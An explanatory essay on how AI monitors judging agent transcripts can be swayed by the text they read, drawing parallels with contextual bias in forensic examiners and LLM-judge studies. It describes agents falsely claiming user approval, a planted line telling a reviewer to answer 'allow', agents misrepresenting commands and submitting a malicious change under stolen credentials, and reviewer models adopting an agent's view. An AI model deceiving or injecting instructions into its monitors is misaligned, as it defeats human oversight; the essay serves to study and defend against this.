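# Keeping AI Monitors from Being Swayed by the Material They Inspect

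## What does an AI monitor do, and how can its material sway it?

An AI monitor is a language model that reads a record of behaviour, called a transcript, and judges whether the behaviour is acceptable. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The behaviour usually comes from an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages, but it can also come from a person chatting with an AI. Depending on the monitor's verdict, the surrounding software allows an action, blocks it, or reports it to a person.

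Others write nearly everything a monitor reads, and some of them have a stake in its verdict. A well-placed sentence can change the verdict without changing the facts. Researchers have seen related weaknesses in LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare texts of any kind, such as school essays or competing answers to a question. Monitoring is one use of an LLM judge, so research on judges is relevant to monitors too.

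### Where monitors work

Some monitors check an agent's actions before they take effect. Claude Code, the programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before running most risky commands. In the newer "auto mode", a second model reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests they saw. When a research vendor inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

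Other monitors read transcripts after the event. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic, starting with probes on a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run in-house. Models also review customers' sessions. Anthropic had a model score each session that its safety pipeline had flagged for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it.

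Monitors also help grade other models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models on sets of problems, and a model can sometimes pass by cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models read each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that it shows a given kind of cheating. CAISI then reports cases whose scores average at least 5.

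In all these settings, people use AI monitors because of the volume of text. The evaluation group METR faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. The three investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of a type that had taken part in the incident.

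### The transcript and its authors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small case from the company's log of real incidents, which the rest of this discussion will use as an example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to the same code. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague and the user may have meant only the local copies, but the deletion was irreversible.

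In a hypothetical version of Anthropic's log, the agent also falsely writes next to the delete command that the user had already approved it. Anthropic worries about this kind of claim, and gives as an example "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

A monitor that inspects the case may have four kinds of text in front of it.

| Part of the transcript | In the branches case | Who writes it | Who could have tampered with it |
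|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | "Clean up old branches" | The user | Authors of any text the user pastes in; another agent, if it issues the instructions |
| The agent's text | The claim that the user had approved | The agent | The agent itself; anyone whose planted instructions it has followed |
| Actions | The command that deletes the shared branches | The agent chooses them and the software records them | An agent that can falsify the record |
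| Tool outputs | The list of branches that the server returned | Programs, websites, files, colleagues | Anyone who can edit those sources, including the agent |

The "user" label can mislead a monitor, even though user messages look like the safest of these because the user is the person whose wishes count. Agents often hand part of a job to a helper agent, and the first agent's instruction then appears as the user message in the helper's transcript. Anthropic points out that this makes the helper's task look fully authorised, whatever the human asked for. And when a monitor is checking people for misuse, the user is the one under suspicion.

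The agent's text includes its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats chain of thought as something to inspect separately from actions, messages between agents and internal activations. Chain of thought can be very revealing, but like everything else the agent writes, it comes from the system being judged and may be slanted in that system's favor.

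Actions are better evidence, because a command has the same effect however the agent describes it. But agents can attach words to their actions, such as a comment in a command or the short description that accompanies a code change. The record of actions can also be false. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts in its Hugging Face dataset contained commands that agents had deliberately misrepresented in some places. All the successful cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

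Tool outputs have the widest range of authors. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text enters the transcript, and a stranger may have written it. Even the harmless-looking branch list contains text that people wrote, because people choose the branch names.

### Noise, bias and deliberate influence

Suppose the monitor lets the agent delete the shared branches. The mistake could have several quite different causes.

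A monitor's error might be random noise. A language model usually picks its next word partly by chance, so a monitor can return different verdicts on the same transcript. Nothing in the material pushes these errors in one direction. If the monitor correctly blocks the deletion on eight readings out of ten, the majority verdict from several runs will usually be right. Averaging across reviewer models, as CAISI does, helps for much the same reason. Repetition does little, however, when a sentence in the transcript pushes every reading the same way.

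That kind of push is contextual bias if the sentence should have no bearing on the judgment. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the user may really have approved deleting one local branch an hour earlier, but that approval doesn't cover a batch of branches that belong to other people. Anthropic found something close to this when it examined dangerous actions that its monitor had allowed. In most of the misses, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but then treated some remark or earlier approval as consent when it did not cover the action. One user, for instance, had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but had never mentioned overwriting the shared history. Reading through misses cannot prove that the stray approval caused them. Testing that would require removing the approval, running the monitor again and checking whether the verdict changed.

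METR's investigators found a broader version of the problem, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocuous description. The reviewing model's account never made clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewing model to look again, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, because the agent had obtained approval from "the board". "The board" was the other agents on the message board where the attack was organised. As in the branches case, the approval came from those with no authority to give it. METR gives no rate for such lapses, so "often" is the impression of three people working quickly.

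Bias can also make a monitor flag harmless work. A security engineer's transcript may be full of words like "exploit" and "attack" because finding weaknesses is the engineer's job. A monitor that reacts to these words will block work the employer asked for.

Deliberate influence is text that someone wrote to change the monitor's verdict, and it takes two forms. Persuasion gives the monitor reasons for a verdict. The claim that the user had approved the deletion is persuasion if the agent knows it is false. In prompt injection, someone places text in the material so that the model treats it as an instruction. A file in the branches case might contain a line telling any model that reviews the session to answer "allow". A monitor that obeys this line no longer assesses whether the user authorised the deletion, while one that accepts the false claim still does so but gets the answer wrong.

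These categories depend on intent, which a monitor cannot observe. An agent might write the same sentence, "the user had already approved this", as a lie or because it misread the conversation. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly to agents that are overeager or honestly mistaken, because it had examples of those from internal testing. The motive hardly matters when judging a single action, since the team loses its branches either way. It matters a good deal when choosing a defence, because an attacker who learns that the monitor has improved can write something new, while accidental text does not change in response.

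### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A monitor can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for monitors, define them in the standard way:

- Miss rate = bad cases the monitor lets through ÷ all bad cases
- False-positive rate = acceptable cases the monitor flags ÷ all acceptable cases

If the monitor allows the shared branches to be deleted, that counts towards its miss rate, while blocking a user who clearly asked to delete one finished branch of their own counts towards its false-positive rate.

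The share of alarms that are real depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad. Say that a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 dangerous actions, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 actions. The operator faces 1,089 alarms, of which about one in twelve is real.

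In general, if *p* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *p* = 0.001, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.01, 8.3% of alarms are real. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, 99% of the same monitor's alarms will be real. AutoMonitor-Bench has that even split, which is reasonable for a test set, but anyone who applies its results to daily traffic has to recalculate this percentage using the share of bad cases in that traffic.

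Instructing a monitor to be more suspicious can make it harder to mislead, but it can also cause many more false alarms. Suppose warier instructions raise the number of dangerous actions caught from 90 to 99, and the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. False alarms then rise from 999 to 4,995, an increase of 3,996, or 444 for each additional dangerous action caught.

Those figures are invented, but real monitors show the same exchange. Anthropic built its approval monitor in two stages. A quick filter with instructions to err on the side of blocking missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. When a slower, more careful reading followed for everything the filter flagged, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Applied to the 100,000 actions above, the filter alone would catch about 93 of the dangerous ones at the price of some 8,500 false alarms,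 and the full system about 83 at the price of 400. (Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested newer models as auditors of agents' logs. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases where an agent had cheated on its task, and around 80% of those where it had hidden its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not yet look feasible where catching almost every instance is vital.

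Across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more acceptable cases. The correlation was only moderate (*r* = −0.54), and some models had lower rates of both errors than others. A better monitor can therefore reduce both, but making a monitor more inclined to flag usually does not. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of agents swayed by misleading cues, it missed very little in almost every category of misbehaviour, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the acceptable cases.

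False alarms cause problems even when blocking the command harms nobody, because people have to review them and get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who receives thousands of doubtful cases from a monitor may start approving them without much scrutiny. Distrusting every mention of approval wouldn't help in the branches case either, because users do sometimes approve deletions, so the monitor has to tell a real approval from a claimed one.

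### A comparison from forensic science

Forensic examiners face a similar difficulty, and their field has worked on it for decades. An examiner compares trace evidence, such as a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene, with reference material, such as a suspect's known prints, and judges whether they could share a source. The examiner may also know the case context, such as that the suspect has confessed or that a detective is sure of the answer. A confession may be good evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether two sets of ridges match. Experiments have found that such knowledge can still shift examiners' conclusions. Telling examiners to be more sceptical would only replace wrongful matches with missed ones. Forensic scientists have instead developed procedures that control what an examiner sees and when, and have tested some of them on working professionals. In the branches case,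 the delete command resembles the trace evidence, the user's request resembles the reference material, and the agent's story about approval resembles the detective's opinion. The comparison is limited because an agent's explanation, unlike a smudged fingerprint, may well have been written with its examiner in mind.

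## How are forensic examiners swayed by what they know about a case?

The mistakes of forensic examiners give some idea of what stray information can do to a judgment even when nobody is trying to deceive.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI for help. An FBI examiner marked seven features on one of the prints and ran a computer search of the millions of prints in the bureau's files. The search produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March, after a side-by-side comparison, the examiner declared that Mayfield had left the print. A second examiner, who knew of this conclusion, confirmed it, and a unit chief agreed.

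The Spanish police laboratory made its own comparison, and on 13 April the FBI learned that the result was negative. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish laboratory doubted the match, the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in it. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert working for the court agreed with the FBI, and on the same day the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its match on 24 May.

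*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the error in unusual detail. It was written by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice, which the FBI is part of. Once the office's investigators had Daoud's prints, they could compare what the FBI had seen in the smudged print with the finger that made it.

Fingerprint examiners compare the places where ridges end or split in two. The FBI's chart marked 15 such features that the trace and Mayfield's finger supposedly shared. Ten were real, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. The two men's fingers had a similar arrangement of ridges, an extremely rare coincidence of the kind that a search through millions of prints is good at finding. The other five features did not exist. The review's chapter on causes, *Assessment of the Causes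 of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, describes those parts of the trace as ambiguous or blurred, with little or nothing to suggest a feature to anyone who had not seen Mayfield's clear print.

The first examiner marked seven features in the trace before the search. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed the type or position of five of them, which brought the trace closer to Mayfield's print. Four of those five original readings had been right. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. After finding ten points of real similarity, the examiner began to use Mayfield's print to interpret the trace, then counted the features found this way as further agreement.

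The examiners treated differences between the prints more leniently. The whole upper left part of the trace did not fit Mayfield's finger, and they attributed this to a separate touch, although the ridges continued consistently across the gap. Under the FBI's own rules, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out a match. The unit chief also found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but they appeared on only one of Mayfield's prints on file and not on another impression of the same finger made the same day.

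The examiners could have made these errors without any prejudice against Mayfield. He is a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The examiners knew neither fact when they made the match, but they knew both by the time the Spanish result arrived. One of them admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a bland figure from American advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically. The Inspector General concluded that such facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though overconfidence and the similarity of the prints mattered more.

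A panel of seven outside experts had blamed two further influences, the pressure of a famous case and the second examiner's knowledge of the first one's verdict. The Inspector General found no evidence that pressure contributed, and the examiners' failure to match most of the other Madrid prints counts against it. The evidence on the second influence was not compelling either way, partly because the second examiner refused an interview and had not been required to write down any reasons. The investigators gave some weight to the fact that the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. But that expert also knew what the FBI had concluded, and later described a moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so his error does little to rule out knowledge of an earlier verdict as a cause.

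### The same evidence with a different story

The Mayfield error is a single case, explained with hindsight. An experiment can keep the evidence the same and change only what the examiner knows. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and David Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, used the Mayfield case to run such an experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, they told five experts that the prints they were given were the ones wrongly matched in that case. Each expert was actually given a pair from another case that they had declared a match some years before. Four of the five changed their answer this time, with three saying the prints did not match and one unable to decide.

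Telling examiners that a pair of prints is a famous mistake gives them a strong hint. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton instead used information that examiners might hear in ordinary work. Six examiners re-judged prints from their own past cases, and for some pairs the researchers mentioned that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments (four of 24) after hearing this information.

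Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) found something similar with DNA, which has a reputation as the most objective kind of forensic evidence. They took a mixture of several people's DNA from a real gang rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others, and they had concluded that one of those others could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts from another laboratory the same data without this background. One agreed with the original conclusion, four called the evidence inconclusive, and twelve excluded the man.

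This comparison is limited evidence because nobody assigned analysts to the two groups at random, the original analysts worked in a different laboratory, and only one mixture was involved. The 17 analysts also disagreed among themselves without a story about the case to sway them. Their disagreement does show how much room there was for such a story to influence them. Dror calls this room for discretion "forensic degrees of freedom".

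Even the order in which fingerprint candidates are listed can sway examiners. When examiners search a database, the software ranks the candidates by similarity. Dror and colleagues (2012) ran real searches, shuffled the results and gave them to 23 examiners, who went through 3,680 lists in total. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

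Stewart and Kukucka tested this kind of influence on face matching. Police who have a picture of an unknown offender can use software to search for similar faces, and a person then decides whether any of these candidates is the offender. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the American public two simulated searches, each with one surveillance image and three candidates. The candidates were look-alikes who were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

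In one search, each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the top score as more similar to the offender (4.21 on average) than the faces with the middle score (3.58) or the lowest (3.20). But the scores had no effect on whom they picked. Among the 110 people who chose someone, the three candidates got 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the choices.

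The other search gave the candidates random life stories. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the Coast Guard, and one was already in prison when the crime took place. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 23% the Coast Guard veteran, and 26% the prisoner, who could not have committed the crime. Similarity ratings shifted much less in this search.

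These participants were not experts, and many had paid little attention. Only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just read. The faces in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with life stories were all black, so it is unclear whether stories sway people more than numbers do or whether the second set of faces was harder for a mostly white group to compare.

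### Perception and thresholds

Knowing about a case can change what an examiner sees. The FBI examiner, for example, found ridge endings in a blur because Mayfield's print had them in that place. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* notes that examiners base their interpretation on their analysis, so a bias in one affects the other.

Context can also change how much similarity an examiner requires before declaring a match, without changing how similar the prints look. In signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling such decisions, the examiner perceives some amount of similarity in each comparison and declares a match if that amount passes a threshold. Pairs of prints from the same finger usually look more similar than pairs from different fingers, but their ranges of similarity overlap, so any threshold produces some errors.

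The criminologist William Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted this model to the most extensive accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. He set the average similarity of different-finger pairs at 0 and their standard deviation at 1. On that scale, same-finger pairs averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.54, and the examiners' threshold for a match was 2.97. If *t* is the threshold and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then

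- share of same-finger pairs declared a match = 1 − Φ((*t* − 3.52) ÷ 1.54)
- share of different-finger pairs declared a match = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a declared match is worth as evidence. These are the results for an examiner who becomes steadily less demanding:

| Threshold | Same-finger pairs matched | Different-finger pairs matched | Likelihood ratio |
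|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | about 430 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | about 230 |
| 2.50 | 75% | 0.62% | about 120 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | about 37 |

(Thompson's own figures for the ratio are slightly higher, at about 500 for the first row and 38.7 for the last.) Between the first and last rows, correct matches rise by less than a third, while false ones increase fifteenfold. The examiner may not notice the change, and a court won't either, because the report reads "match" in both cases. Anthropic made the same trade-off when it set its quick filter to err on the side of blocking, but it chose its threshold and measured the result.

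Experiments seldom show which of the two routes an influence took. Stewart and Kukucka's results hint that an influence can take one route without the other. Random scores changed how similar the faces looked without changing the choices, while criminal records changed the choices but barely changed the similarity ratings. This evidence is weak because the two searches also differed in many other ways.

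### Does context make examiners more accurate?

Some researchers think this worry is misplaced, because a confession is evidence and an examiner who takes it into account should be right more often. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) found partial support for this view in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people short videos of a person in a corridor, followed by a photograph of a face, and asked whether it was the same person. Some videos came with a statement that the two matched. When the statement was true, people were more accurate, more confident and faster.

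Unsurprisingly, true hints help. Stewart and Kukucka object that a decision which is right because of a hint gives a court no information about the faces, though the court will assume that it does. Suppose a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, and a fingerprint match has a likelihood ratio of 430. Jurors who treat these as independent will multiply them and get 4,300. But if the examiner heard about the confession and lowered the threshold for a match to 2.00, the match has a likelihood ratio of only 37. The true product is then 370, and the jurors' figure is too high because they counted part of the confession twice.

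Thompson calculated the effects of such shifts in a simplified legal system with one examiner and one eyewitness. The eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. When the threshold for a match falls from 3 to 2, and the threshold for ruling someone out falls with it, the share of guilty suspects convicted rises from 62% to 74%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted rises from 1.6% to 6.3%. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) write in *Science, evidence, law, and justice* that this analysis "proves" that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting the innocent.

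Thompson's model scores each correct verdict as +1, each false acquittal as −1 and each false conviction as −10. The strictest threshold he tried gives the best total if only 10% of suspects are guilty, and the most lenient gives the best total if 90% are. An examiner who could tell strong cases from weak ones might therefore do some good by adjusting the threshold to match.

Thompson doubts that examiners can do this. They hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case is not the examiners' job. He also thinks it may be wrong to put an innocent person at greater risk just because most other suspects are guilty.

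Much of this dispute depends on who makes the final decision. Someone deciding the whole case should use all the good evidence. Double counting starts when one contributor uses another's evidence without saying so and a third person counts both contributions as separate evidence. In the branches case, a monitor that allows the deletion because the agent mentioned an approval has added no evidence beyond the agent's claim, but an engineer who sees both the claim and the monitor's verdict may think that two sources agree.

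### Why care and experience do not protect

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) sorts the sources of bias into eight kinds. Some arise from the particular case, some from the person working on it, and one from human nature.

| Arises from | Source of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The evidence itself | A horrific crime provokes anger or sympathy |
| The case | Reference material | A suspect's clear print suggests features in a blurred one |
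| The case | Contextual information | The examiner hears about a criminal record |
| The person | Base rates | A pathologist who has seen many homicides of one type expects another |
| The person | Organisational factors | An expert works for one side of a legal dispute |
| The person | Training and education | Police learn to presume that a suspect is guilty |
| The person | Personal factors | A detective was once a victim of the same crime |
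| Human nature | How the brain works | Expectations steer attention automatically |

The list is useful because different sources need different remedies. The FBI's examiners did not know Mayfield's religion, so hiding it would not have prevented the match. His fingerprint misled them, and they had to look at it to make the comparison. The Inspector General therefore recommended that examiners record what they see in the trace before they look at the suspect's print, which is the idea behind linear sequential unmasking.

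Dror argues that examiners cannot overcome bias through willpower. The brain always uses expectations to decide what to attend to and how to interpret it, because it could not handle all the incoming information otherwise. This happens without awareness, so examiners cannot correct it by resolving to be objective. Trying hard to suppress a thought can even make it more influential. Dror also argues that experience does not protect people, because it consists partly of stronger expectations and quicker mental shortcuts. He warns against assuming that AI and other technology must be free of bias.

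There is less direct evidence on expertise than Dror's confidence might suggest. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that compared how susceptible forensic experts and novices are to bias. In that study, van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) found that misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates about equally at a mock crime scene. Curley and colleagues found that being good at recognising faces did not protect people from being swayed by the statements they read, but only one of their 195 participants counted as a "super-recogniser", so they could conclude little about exceptional ability. Professional face examiners seem to be more cautious than novices about declaring matches, which would prevent some wrong identifications.

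Examiners tend to trust experience and effort to protect them from bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, but only about 52% thought so of their own discipline, and about 26% thought that bias affected their own judgments. Most believed that they were immune or could reduce bias by trying to set their expectations aside, and fewer than half supported blind testing. The survey cannot show that any particular examiner is biased, but the three percentages are hard to reconcile because the respondents work in the disciplines they were judging. The percentages also suggest that asking examiners whether something influenced them is a poor way to find out.

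### How strong is the evidence?

Curley and colleagues call research on contextual bias in forensic judgment "still in its infancy". Cooper and Meterko's systematic review (2019) found 29 studies of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines, but judged two of them too flawed to be useful, and not all of the rest found an effect. Curley and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they quote the review for the claim that 29 studies demonstrate confirmation bias. Of the 11 studies that gave practitioners or trainees information about the suspect or the crime, nine found that it influenced their conclusions. All four studies that varied how examiners used reference material also found an effect, as did all four that revealed an earlier decision. Eleven of the 29 studies dealt with fingerprints, and the other 13 disciplines had between one and three studies each.

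The famous fingerprint experiments involved only five and six examiners, which is an obvious weakness. Thompson cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice, without being told any story about the case, reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. The 17% figure, which represents four changes out of 24, is not clearly higher. The experiment with shuffled lists provides much stronger evidence, because it covered thousands of searches and chance alone would not favour whichever print came first. Together, the studies make a good case that examiners can be swayed, but they do not establish the size of the effect.

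Critics also point out that researchers pick ambiguous items, where an effect is most likely to appear. Stewart and Kukucka list studies in which context had more influence when fingerprints were difficult, bite marks were distorted, or lie-detector charts were inconclusive. The 17% is therefore not the share of all fingerprint work that is biased. But hard comparisons are where the serious mistakes happen. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on the board that investigated wrong identifications told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 of them, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Such searches return the closest look-alikes in a huge database, so as databases grow, examiners will see more of the confusing cases that experimenters now have to seek out.

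Some experiments have found no effect. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts the same poor-quality print and told some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. About half of those who read the account of the crime felt it had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ. Kerstholt and colleagues found that expectations had no effect on Dutch examiners of shoe prints (2007) or bullets (2010).

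Two features of Hall and Player's study could explain its result. The seriousness of a crime, unlike a confession, gives an examiner no reason to think that a particular suspect did it, and the experts knew they were taking part in a study. The Dutch experiments are harder to dismiss because they did suggest an answer to the examiners. But they were small, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect and can also exaggerate one. Some disciplines may well be less vulnerable than others, perhaps because their methods leave less to discretion, but there are too few studies in each to rank them.

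The biggest gap in the evidence is that no one has measured how often context changes conclusions in ordinary casework. Examiners are often exposed to such context. Dror cites research in which fingerprint examiners received information about the suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time. But its effect is hard to measure because laboratories rarely learn the true answer in a real case, and a correct conclusion doesn't show whether the examiner relied on the ridges or on a hint. The FBI discovered its mistake about Mayfield only because police in another country kept looking and found the man who had touched the bag.

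## Are AI monitors swayed in similar ways?

Researchers can easily test whether a sentence sways a language model by deleting it from the material, running the model again and comparing the verdicts. A laboratory can't do the same with a fingerprint examiner, who can't forget hearing about the confession. Most such experiments have tested LLM judges that choose the better of two answers to a question, but some have tested models that look for security flaws or watch conversations, which is closer to a monitor's work.

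### One stream of text

A fingerprint examiner sees the ridges on a screen and hears about the confession from a detective, so a laboratory can withhold the confession and still show the ridges. But a language model receives its instructions, the evidence and other people's claims about the evidence as one sequence of text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, for example, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each LLM judge a single message containing the instructions, a question, two answers and sometimes a planted claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Chat systems mark who wrote which part, and developers train models to take account of these marks, but the model still has to work out from the text which sentences are evidence and which are somebody's opinion of it. In the branches case, the delete command and the agent's claim about approval appear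 next to each other.

Models also learn from human writing, where experts usually deserve more trust than beginners and popular answers are often decent. A model that has learned these rules of thumb may apply them where they don't hold.

In other ways a model is better suited to this work than a person. It doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. It remembers nothing from one call to the next unless the operator puts it in the text, so it starts its thousandth transcript in the same state as its first. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, grew careless after 50 requests.

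An operator can also send a model exactly the same case twice. Lukassen and colleagues did this with 972 prompts. Five LLM judges from 2026 repeated about 91% to 98% of their verdicts on a varied set of user requests, and 97% to 99.6% on questions from mathematics and science. This gives a measure of random noise, which can then be subtracted:

excess = share of verdicts that change when a cue is added − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

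If a planted sentence changes 26 verdicts in 100 and plain repetition changes 10, the sentence's estimated effect is the difference, 16 in 100. This can slightly understate the effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the sentence caused. Dror and Charlton's experiment with confessions and alibis had no correction for changes that plain repetition would produce.

### Identical evidence, different context

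The closest parallel to the forensic experiments comes from computer security. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models judged pieces of code in three programming languages to be safe or vulnerable. The code stayed the same, while the text around it was either reassuring or alarming. Average susceptibility, measured as the gap in results between the two versions, was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier scan result and 18.4% for the code author's standing.

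With the alarming versions, the models flagged more of the vulnerable code and more of the safe code, by nearly equal amounts, so they were no better at finding flaws. A shift in threshold would produce the same pattern in Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw, so some of their correct answers had no sound basis. Context also swayed their judgments 1.3 to 2 times as much on flaws that took reasoning to find as on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern, much as suggestion sways examiners more on difficult fingerprints than on clear ones.

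The 33.2% needs careful interpretation because the wording of the task is arguably relevant information. An operator who asks a model to hunt for threats may well want more flags than one who asks for a routine check. Shahriar and colleagues also limited explanations to ten words, which may have limited the models' reasoning. Still, the result means that two operators who think they have given a monitor the same job could get quite different miss rates.

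Asking the model whether something influenced it is little help. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers or stories and give a brief reason. Each text carried an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku chose between stories, the change was 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either. A recent date might be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better.

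Explanations could also suggest bias where there was little. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned an author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices. These models are one or two generations old, and each condition used only 100 pairs. Still, the models' failure to mention what swayed them resembles forensic examiners' confidence that they are not biased themselves. An operator who relied on a monitor's explanations to find bias would miss most of it.

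### Which biases have faded

Some of the best-known weaknesses of LLM judges are disappearing. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, while none of the five judges from 2026 changed more than 6. All of them had been told to ignore the order, but the instruction alone was not enough for the older ones. Being told that most people preferred the worse answer also no longer swayed any of the 2026 judges enough to count as a bias, which required the changes beyond chance to be clearly above 5 in 100.

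Emotional tone still sways newer judges about as much as it did older ones. The researchers tested this with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The newer judges were also less likely to choose a good answer when it carried an invented citation or was padded with extra words. On the mathematics and science questions, the 2026 judges picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time before such rewriting and padding, and 77% to 84% afterwards. Some of this may not be bias, since an emotional rewrite may make an explanation less clear, and distrusting a fake citation may be good sense.

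The older biases can also return when an operator switches to a cheaper monitor. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much, so these models appeal to anyone with millions of transcripts to check. The order of the answers biased all eight. The claim about majority opinion changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than chance would for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 more for two decision models built on it.

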